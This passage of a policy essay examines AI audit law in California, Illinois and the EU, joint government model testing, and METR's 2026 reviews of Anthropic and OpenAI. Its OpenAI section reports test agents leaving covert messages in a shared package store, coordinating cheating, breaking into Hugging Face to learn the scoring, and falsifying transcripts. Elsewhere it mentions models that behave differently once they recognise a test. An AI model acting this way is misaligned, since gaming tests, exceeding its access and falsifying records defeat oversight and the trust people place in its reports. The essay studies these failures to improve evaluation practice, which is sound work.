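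The final version seems better for anyone who has to rely on audits. Developers would have had reason to buy a certificate that shifted the burden of proof even from a certifier nobody respected, just as an AAA rating was worth money to banks that did not believe it. However, audits under the law are voluntary, and developers with less to gain in court have less reason to pay for them.

Legislators also dropped the part of the bill closest to model evaluation. The California Assembly's *SB 813* analyses an earlier version, in which an audit could assess an AI model against an "advanced safety standard". The final law defines an audit as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

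### A register of auditors by 2029

The governor approved a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of this kind must first register with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must list their certifications and the standards they use, and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The state will publish this information with a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement.

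The register will be a directory of auditors, who join by supplying information and paying a fee. Nobody checks their competence first, so registration does not show an overseer that an auditor is competent. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem.

The rules on how auditors work are more promising. An auditor may not examine its own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area of the company in the previous 12 months. Its report must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its evidence or access. The auditor must keep the documentation behind its results for at least ten years.

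This last rule could clash with the Illinois Act, which lets a developer forbid an auditor to keep materials. Illinois doesn't require this restriction, so a developer that wanted one audit to serve both states could choose not to impose it. California's rule would still not give a second overseer any right to see the files. The agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint, but an official in Illinois or Brussels would have to rely on voluntary cooperation.

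AB 1405 also deems licensed accountants to meet its requirements on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them, and they must still keep their documentation for ten years. California can reasonably rely on a profession that already has ethics rules and peer review, but some accounting firms issue near-identical SOC 2 reports, which is a reason for caution. The ethics rules also require competence, so an accountant who knows nothing about AI should decline the work or hire someone who does.

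### Foreign certifiers in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces, separately from general-purpose models such as Claude. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, the kind of private certifier that approved PIP's implants. Under *Article 39* of the Act, a certifier outside the EU may give this approval if its country has an agreement with the EU and the certifier meets the EU's requirements for notified bodies or equivalent ones. In *Recital 127*, an explanatory passage in the Act, legislators urge the European Commission to pursue such agreements.

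The EU would accept foreign certifiers, but they would have to apply European requirements. A certifier in Japan, for example, could inspect a Japanese company's facial-recognition software and approve it for sale in Europe, but the EU would not accept a report written for a Japanese regulator. The company could still save money if the certifier collected the evidence for both reports in one visit, as auditors do for the five regulators in the medical-device programme.

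### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

Foreign evaluators do not need such an agreement to assess Europe's most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and whose conclusions the developer does not control. The definition does not restrict where the evaluator is based, so a British or American group could qualify.

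The code calls for model evaluations as well as compliance audits. Both the developer's staff and outside evaluators test the model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says the outside evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

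That second exemption also reuses an evaluation, because evidence about an old model replaces a test of a new one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on simple, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The old model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment. But models that were on sale before the code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as the comparison if the developer knows them well and has no other reason to think them unsafe. Some of these models may never have had an outside test. The exemption also depends on the developer noticing which differences matter, a judgment Boeing's engineers got wrong with MCAS.

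The code goes further on re-performance than any of the American laws. Evaluations should be reproducible, meaning that someone using the same data, computer code and conditions would get consistent results. A developer can show this by having an independent group repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, enough of the data, computer code and documentation. The AI Office could then re-run part of a test without trusting the evaluator's summary. The code also suggests reporting how often graders agree with each other, which would help an overseer judge the difficult cases in a biology test. These are examples of good evidence, so a developer could choose others.

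### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office is also working out which outside evaluators count as qualified and independent. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposed system for scoring them, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns and suggested changes to how the system scores financial and management independence. In its October report on the workshop, the AI Office said its views were open to change.

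Independence needs a common definition because an auditor may qualify as independent under one law but not another. Suppose a small firm earns 70% of its income from auditing one AI developer, and neither company owns a stake in the other. Illinois would probably allow the audit, because the fees are legal and there is no ownership stake. California's AB 1405 is less clear, because it doesn't bar an auditor for reasonable pay alone but does bar one with a business relationship that could be expected to impair objectivity. European rules would probably exclude the firm because it depends financially on the developer. If an overseer in Paris accepted the firm's report because Illinois had allowed the audit, it would be relying on an evaluator that its own rules probably exclude.

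A published score could save every overseer from investigating each evaluator separately. But if the AI Office adds points for expertise to points for independence, a highly expert group that depends on a developer for money could still score well. Financial auditors do not let expertise make up for a lack of independence, and a separate minimum for each would prevent it here. Even a perfect score would not show that a particular test was long enough or asked the right questions, because the score would describe the evaluator in general.

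The scores may have limited use even within the Commission. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office said the workshop would not cover the requirements for its scientific panel or for independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate models on its behalf. A group good enough for a developer to hire could therefore still have to prove itself again before the Commission could use it.

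### Auditing before anyone agrees on the standards

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature", according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. She argued that AI auditing had no objective standards or professional framework for judging auditors, so a register would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses, some of which would have to pay for audits, but the final law is partly consistent with her point, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

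Her objection is weaker for how auditors work than for the criteria they apply. Accountants already have standards for planning an audit, gathering evidence and staying independent, and much of this applies to AI companies as well as banks. But they lack an agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough. Illinois avoids this problem by having auditors check each developer against the developer's own framework and a short list of legal duties.

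That makes an audit possible in 2028, but hard for several overseers to rely on. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for biological risks with 50 experts over three months, and another promises an afternoon of automated questions. If both keep their promises, both get clean reports, and an overseer could not tell from those reports which model is more dangerous. A service organisation also chooses the control objectives it is audited against, but its auditor must judge whether they are reasonable. The Illinois Act does not expressly give AI auditors that duty, and it should be among the first things the state adds.

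iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a 2024 European technical report that examines how the existing international standard for product certifiers could apply to high-risk AI and identifies gaps in current schemes. California's agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission develop the standards for auditors. Under the final law, the agency instead identifies and considers standards that others have written, which is quicker but leaves it dependent on what they produce.

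The first Illinois audits can begin on 1 January 2028, the same day as California's deadline for its criteria and a year before its register becomes compulsory, so the first auditors will have to choose many of their own methods. Illinois requires them to describe those methods in their reports. Officials elsewhere can then compare how different firms approached the same ten topics, unless developers redact the descriptions.

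## Joint government tests of AI models: whether a result repeats

The first Illinois auditors will choose many of their own methods, and nobody will know how much those choices matter until two firms examine the same developer. Since late 2024, government teams in several countries have done something similar by giving the same tests to the same AI models and comparing the results. Their scores were often within a few percentage points of each other, but in one case they were 23 points apart.

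The teams belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network published its first shared guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers.

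### Who tested what

The network has run three joint exercises, and Singapore and South Korea published a fourth between themselves in June 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Graders | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics; reading comprehension; questions in 14 languages | Answer keys | The US, UK and Singapore ran the first two; the US ran the third |
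| Second, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Requests for harmful or private information, in 10 languages | An AI model and people | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
| Third, 2025 | Four main models, unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in 9 languages; hacking puzzles | Two AI models and people; for the puzzles, a hidden code to find | Singapore for fraud and leaks; the UK, EU and Australia for the puzzles |
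| Singapore–Korea, 2026 | Three models, unnamed | 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks | An AI model; people checked a tenth of the runs | Both countries ran every task |

The network's own exercises tested models that are now old. The third set of results first came out in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Readers can learn little about current models from the scores, but the lessons about method still apply.

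The British and American institutes have also tested commercial models together before release, starting with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They mostly ran separate, complementary tests. This covered more ground than either institute could have alone, but it did not show whether one team could reproduce the other's results. The pilot and the Singapore–Korea exercise are better evidence on that question.

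### How far the results differed

For the pilot, three teams gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same school mathematics problems. Each showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American team's score was 96.4%, the British team's 94.8% and Singapore's 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the length of the reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

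The American and British teams had reported margins of error of about half a point. Those margins account for random variation in the model's answers, but not for a fault in the software, which in this case changed a score by more than six points.

The gap in reading comprehension was larger. It came from prompts that the teams had deliberately written differently, and each score was correct for its own prompt. On a scale that combines wrong and missed answers, Britain's basic instructions produced a score of 73.3, and America's detailed ones produced 82.7.

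Singapore's team might never have looked for its error if the other two teams had not got higher scores. The network now advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large difference. This takes little effort, but an evaluator that looks for mistakes only when its results differ from the developer's will miss any mistakes that make them match. When two teams' results match, overseers should therefore ask whether they matched before the teams compared them.

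In the newest exercise, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents leak private information during ordinary work. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. In one task, the agent arranges a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting, but the notes mention a private plan to consider suing that company. The two institutes agreed on the tasks, the models, the grading questions and the AI model that would do the grading. Each then built its own software and ran every task ten times with each model.

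The table shows how often an agent completed every part of a task and mishandled no information.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five points. On Korea's tasks, each team counted 42 fully successful runs in total, although Singapore excluded 17 unfinished runs from its percentages.

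The exception is model B on Singapore's tasks, which it fully completed in 35 of Singapore's 60 runs but only 21 of Korea's. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. This is the largest of six gaps, which makes chance a somewhat more plausible explanation, but something in the software probably caused it. The safety results were nearly identical, with the model meeting every safety requirement in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's. An overseer worried about leaks could therefore use either team's result, but one assessing how capable the model is would get a different answer from each.

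The two programs differed in several ways, including their limits on the length of a run and how the agent could question a simulated user. The institutes kept these differences on purpose, so the experiment does not show which difference hurt model B's performance.

### What can change a result

An overseer who reads that a model failed a dangerous task should review each step of the test from the beginning, because the model might have succeeded if almost any step had been done differently.

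The evaluator first needs the right model. Several versions may share a name, and companies that host the same version may run it differently. Some save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which can make it less capable.

The evaluator then decides whether to leave the safeguards on. If they are on, the test shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task. If they are off, it shows what someone could get after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. A consumer regulator may care more about the first result, and a security agency about the second.

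The tools a model is given can also affect its results, sometimes indirectly. In the third exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026) gave two models hacking puzzles and removed either the tool for running Python programs or the one for typing commands. Scores fell only a little, because the models usually found a workaround, such as starting Python from the command line. But on one set of puzzles, losing the Python tool raised token use about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. With a tight token limit, the models would probably have failed more often, so an overseer cannot judge the effect of one setting without knowing the others.

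The wording of the prompts had no significant effect on those puzzles overall, though it did on the pilot's reading test. The language can also matter. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 127 attacks that worked in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English.

Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's ability, a process called elicitation. They adjust prompts and settings until the model does its best. If they stop too early, they underestimate the model's ability. But if they adjust them using the same questions that produce the final score, they fit the prompts to those questions and overestimate it. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. On a 200-question test that leaves 40 to 60, which makes the score less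 precise. For example, a score of 80% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

The computing budget is part of this effort. Seah and colleagues doubled the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million and found almost no improvement, but they were testing two older models. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A limit that is high enough for one generation of models can therefore understate what the next can do.

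The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. On one set of 79 puzzles, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of them, and the other model did so on 45. Evaluators also combine attempts differently. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an average score of 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

One report could therefore give 20% and another 89% for the same model on the same task, and both would be correct.

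### Who grades the answers

Many evaluators now use an AI model to grade answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. In the second exercise, the AI's grades differed from human grades on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

In one set of results from Japan, covering 400 answers from each model, people judged 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the AI grader passed 40 of those. It also passed 19 of the second model's 30 unacceptable answers. It never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its mistakes about acceptability made the models look safer. People judged 7.5% of the second model's answers unacceptable, while the AI grader rejected less than 3%. An overseer with a 5% limit would have failed this model based on the human judgments and passed it based on the AI grader's.

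Across the exercise, the AI grader's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

The true disagreement may have been even larger, because the people could see the AI grader's verdicts. In its third exercise, the network put the verdicts on a separate sheet to reduce their influence, though people could still consult them. Disagreement on the fraud and leak tasks ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the grader and the language. Those tasks were also harder to grade, so it is unclear whether the separate sheet made any difference.

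AI graders do much better with narrow questions. Singapore and Korea replaced broad questions, such as whether an email contained sensitive information, with factual ones, such as whether it contained an API key (a password that one program uses to reach another). When people checked a sample, they agreed with the AI grader on 99.3% of the questions from Singapore's runs and 95.6% from Korea's.

In one of the remaining disagreements, an agent had to summarise a set of files without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The AI grader counted this as safe. The human checker said the safety question did not apply, because the agent had never seen the secrets. Canada's team noticed something similar in Farsi, where models often left harmful tasks half done because they could not operate the tools. The team expects these models to become less safe in Farsi as they become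 more capable. An overseer should therefore ask how often the model got far enough to do harm.

### What another team would need

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, the country's AI safety institute recommends as much openness as is safe. Its advice, the network's guidance and the faults found in the joint exercises suggest that another team could repeat a test only if the first team had recorded:

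- the exact version of the model, who hosted it, and any compression
- which safeguards were on, and what the evaluators did to get round them
- the tools, files and internet access that the model had
- the final prompts and settings, and the ones the evaluators tried and dropped
- the limits on tokens and steps, the number of attempts at each task, and how the evaluators combined them into a score
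- the version of the test and its computer code
- the grading instructions, who or what did the grading, and how often a second grader agreed
- the runs they left out, with reasons
- complete logs, with labels that separate practice runs from final ones.

Few published reports contain all this. Even the pilot's three teams, which met every week, had to read each other's code and logs to learn why their mathematics scores differed. An overseer that plans to rely on a result should ask for access to the logs when it receives the report, while the evaluators still remember what they did and the model is still running.

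The network's guidance excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps novices, although these include many of the most important tests for serious dangers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will focus particularly on agents in their next guidance. Until then, overseers that want to share such tests must agree on the details themselves.

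### Fifty failures and three overseers

A hypothetical evaluator asks a model to take control of a water company's simulated network, and the model fails in all 50 attempts. The model may still be capable of succeeding, because one that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts would fail all 50 about 8% of the time.

To find out how high the success rate could plausibly be, the evaluator looks for the rate p at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

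(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 5.8%. Three overseers receive this result.

One overseer is considering a trial in which engineers watch every session and can shut the model down. This overseer accepts a success rate of up to 10%, so the result is good enough, and 29 failures would have been enough.

Another overseer is considering a release to the general public, and its limit is 1%. It needs 299 attempts without a success, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 50 times in a row about 61% of the time, so 50 failures are only weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. If this overseer can get the same version and copy the conditions exactly, it can count the 50 attempts and run another 249, which saves about a sixth of the work. A single success in the 299 attempts would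 raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, above its limit.

Even 1% may be too high if attackers can keep trying. By the same arithmetic, someone who makes 299 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The last overseer supervises hospitals that use a later version of the model, which can also browse the web and run programs. The evaluator never tested that version or those tools, so the 50 failures set no upper bound for this version. This overseer needs either a new test or a smaller "bridging test" that compares the two versions to see whether the old result still holds.

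### When fifty attempts amount to one

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. A faulty test machine breaks this assumption. In the third exercise, both models failed all ten attempts at the same hacking puzzle. The puzzle needed a file from the internet, and in the log the evaluators examined, the test machine could not find the address. The evaluators could open the file in an ordinary browser. A single fault therefore probably caused all 20 failures, so they provide almost no evidence about either model.

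Running more attempts does not solve this problem. If there is a 10% chance that a fault makes success impossible, a model that would otherwise succeed every time still has a 10% chance of failing all 50 attempts, or all 5,000. Testers would do much better to first have an expert, or a program that already contains the solution, complete the task on the same machine. An overseer should ask for proof that somebody did this before relying on any result of zero.

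Reusing prompts causes a similar problem. The 50 attempts might consist of five prompts used ten times each. If success depends mostly on the prompt, the evaluator has in effect made about five attempts, and the upper bound is 45% instead of 5.8%. Attempts can also affect each other, for example if the developer's monitoring system detects the early ones and blocks the rest.

Models can also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, as some agents did in the third exercise and the Singapore–Korea exercise. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

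### When the model changes

The hospital overseer could begin its bridging test with easier networks that the old version sometimes broke into. The old version never broke into the water company's network, so a model could be much better and still score zero there.

The overseer would first run the old version to check that its own equipment roughly reproduces the evaluator's scores. It would then run the new version, first without the new tools and then with them. If the old version succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts, and the new one in 22 without the tools and 41 with them, the tools make a large difference, and the overseer has to test the water company's network again. It can still reuse the simulation and the grading rules, which may have been the most expensive part.

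If all three scores are about the same, the overseer has some reason to think the old result still holds. It should also consider whether web access gives the model a new way to do harm that none of these tasks includes. The comparison does not produce an upper bound for the new version, so an overseer with a limit of 1% would still need its own 299 attempts. A bridging test also requires the old version, so developers should keep tested versions available long enough for the comparison.

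The network's guidance has evaluators record the model's version, but it does not cover how to interpret results, so overseers have to decide when a result expires. They could list the events that end a result's validity, such as a new version, a new tool, a weaker safeguard or a larger token limit. Somebody must also tell overseers when one of these events happens. An AI developer will know about a change before anyone else does, just as Boeing was the first to know that its safety assessment covered a weaker version of MCAS than the one that flew.

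A result can also become outdated when the model stays the same, because people find better ways to prompt it. An overseer that relies on a model's failure at a task should therefore review that result whenever someone publishes a method that works on similar models.

### When evaluators may keep the test secret

Some records that another team needs would be dangerous if they leaked. The Canadian institute would withhold questions about weapons and cyberattacks, working methods for bypassing safeguards, and test questions that developers could use for training. It suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer.

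Different test materials need to be kept secret from different people. A working attack on a model's safeguards is dangerous in public, but the developer needs it to fix the weakness. A central bank can read ordinary test questions with little harm, but a developer might train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make the test worthless.

An evaluator is justified in withholding test content from an overseer if a leak could do serious harm and the overseer can make its decision without the content. A bank supervisor, for example, needs to know that the model failed 50 times, which version was tested, and whether anyone was defending the network, but not the code for the attacks. But if a health regulator must decide whether 200 biology questions cover the practical steps where novices usually fail, somebody it trusts has to read the questions. It could send one expert to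 read them in a secure room, or ask another government to re-grade a sample. The second option is easier to arrange, but the regulator must then trust the other government's work too.

The need for secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts, the model's version, the runs left out or how often the graders agreed. These facts would hardly help an attacker, and overseers cannot judge the result without them.

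Deciding which governments to trust is harder. An overseer could start with the network's members, but Brazil and India are not among them, and Germany takes part only through the European Union. Membership may not guarantee access either. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says that its AI centre will advocate for US interests in the network as well as for sound methods. Even Britain, one of the network's most experienced members, reportedly came close to losing its early access to American models in September. An overseer that can neither see the evidence nor find anyone it trusts to examine it on its behalf should treat the result as background and do as much testing as it would have without it.

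## METR's 2026 reviews: one outside reviewer and evidence others cannot see

An overseer that cannot see the evidence about a model can at least find out whether somebody independent has seen it. In 2026 the independent reviewer was often METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, read material that neither company had published, and published as much as the company allowed. METR's *Updates* lists six pieces of work on Anthropic between March and November. One tested a model before release, and another was a three-week attempt to find weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents.

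### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's most ambitious review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help to build their successors, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the review at Anthropic's offices from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got better access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received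 the chance to try the unreleased models, so it ran no model evaluation of its own.

The main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. A useful date for each model was the day most Anthropic employees could use it, because some models were never released publicly.

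Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

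The estimate is a ratio, so it depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards (the units are invented), giving a ratio of 1.9. If better measurements showed that the earlier pace was 13.6 points a year, the ratio would fall to 1.4, even though Anthropic's later pace was unchanged.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, which means the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were working about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster work by staff may not speed up model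 improvement by the same amount, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. In November, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed evidence. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster.

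If the worry is that AI is advancing too quickly, publishing a guide to speeding it up would make the problem worse. That is a better reason for secrecy than the usual appeal to trade secrets. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader can't tell which passages the company removed for safety and which it removed to protect that lead.

A regulator with only the public text can look up the scores of released models and recalculate that part of the trend. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that explanation untenable, and the regulator has to trust Anthropic for those scores. It also has to trust METR's judgment, because METR says that much of the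 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, the public text is enough for some decisions. Suppose an overseer accepts evaluations up to a year old. If models now improve twice as fast, they change as much in six months as they used to in twelve. At 1.3 times the old pace, the same change takes about nine months, and at 3 times it takes four. The overseer can safely shorten its limit without seeing the redacted evidence, though it can't calculate the new limit precisely.

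It could not use the public text to forecast whether the pace will keep rising, because that depends on the bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted. It also could not judge whether Anthropic uses enough of its computing power for safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided that power between safety and improving its models, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

One overseer, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, requested the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argues that a good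 reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. White's letter does not address this argument, because it rules out showing the committee the material without discussing confidential terms.

### Less than two, or roughly two

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

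The plausible range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public sentence was arithmetically defensible, but it presented a close call as a clear negative. A regulator could not have discovered this from the public report.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The agreement could partly reassure an overseer deciding whether to demand an immediate halt, but one checking whether Anthropic had followed its safety policy would have to resolve the disagreement, which requires the private figures.

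In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) assessed the same part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence, but it agreed partly because of its own tests of the model.

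A regulator could check much of this criticism for itself, because it concerns reasoning that Anthropic had published. But a regulator that saw only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would not have learned about the weak argument. It might also have counted METR's tests and METR's review as two separate pieces of support, even though the review rested partly on the tests.

The company's report also relied on unpublished internal evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to omit that evidence. An overseer should therefore not assume that an evaluator who approved a company's conclusion also approved its decision to withhold evidence.

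### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and they used it to organise cheating. Eventually hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

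METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

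OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators first had two days. To its credit, OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had put the data together and what was missing. If the investigation had stopped after the first visit, it would have used a narrower set of data, and readers might not have noticed.

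The length of the transcripts also limited the review, because it led the investigators to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some figures come from small samples. For example, 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had taken on work that originated with one leading agent, which is compatible with a true share of about 15% to 49%.

The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications METR saw were small. But an investigator who later found the archive in perfect order would have learned little from that, as with the batch records at PIP. Comparing the transcripts with logs from machines that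 the agents could not reach would help.

A regulator reading the public report can judge whether the agents' quoted reasoning supports METR's account of the motive. However, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred, so the public report paraphrases some of them. Hugging Face could presumably compare the account of the attack with its own records. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading and OpenAI's selection of the conversations between agents.

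That is enough for a regulator to warn every developer that isolated agents may be able to communicate through shared software. One real example supports the warning, whatever the missing transcripts contain. The report would not justify letting OpenAI restart similar tests, because METR did not examine the fixes. It also does not establish why the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR has said elsewhere that a full investigation would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and might take weeks or months.

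### Who pays METR, and who can stop it publishing

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Relying on donations removes the most obvious problem with credit ratings and device certificates, which is that the company being assessed pays for them. An overseer should still ask who the donors are and whether they own shares in AI companies.

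METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It used roughly $400,000 of credits from OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation. Credits used to investigate a company are of little benefit to METR itself, but METR also uses companies' models for its own research and engineering. If it fell out with a large developer, it could therefore lose access to those models as well as the chance to do an assessment.

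Job offers are a harder problem. METR disclosed that one team member had been discussing a role at Anthropic during its assessment of the company. The person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work. METR's openness and the person's decision to decline are somewhat reassuring. But leading AI companies want to hire the people who are able to assess them, so other evaluators will face the same problem. California's AB 1405 covers an auditor's jobs in the previous 12 months, but for evaluators, a rule about the next job might matter more.

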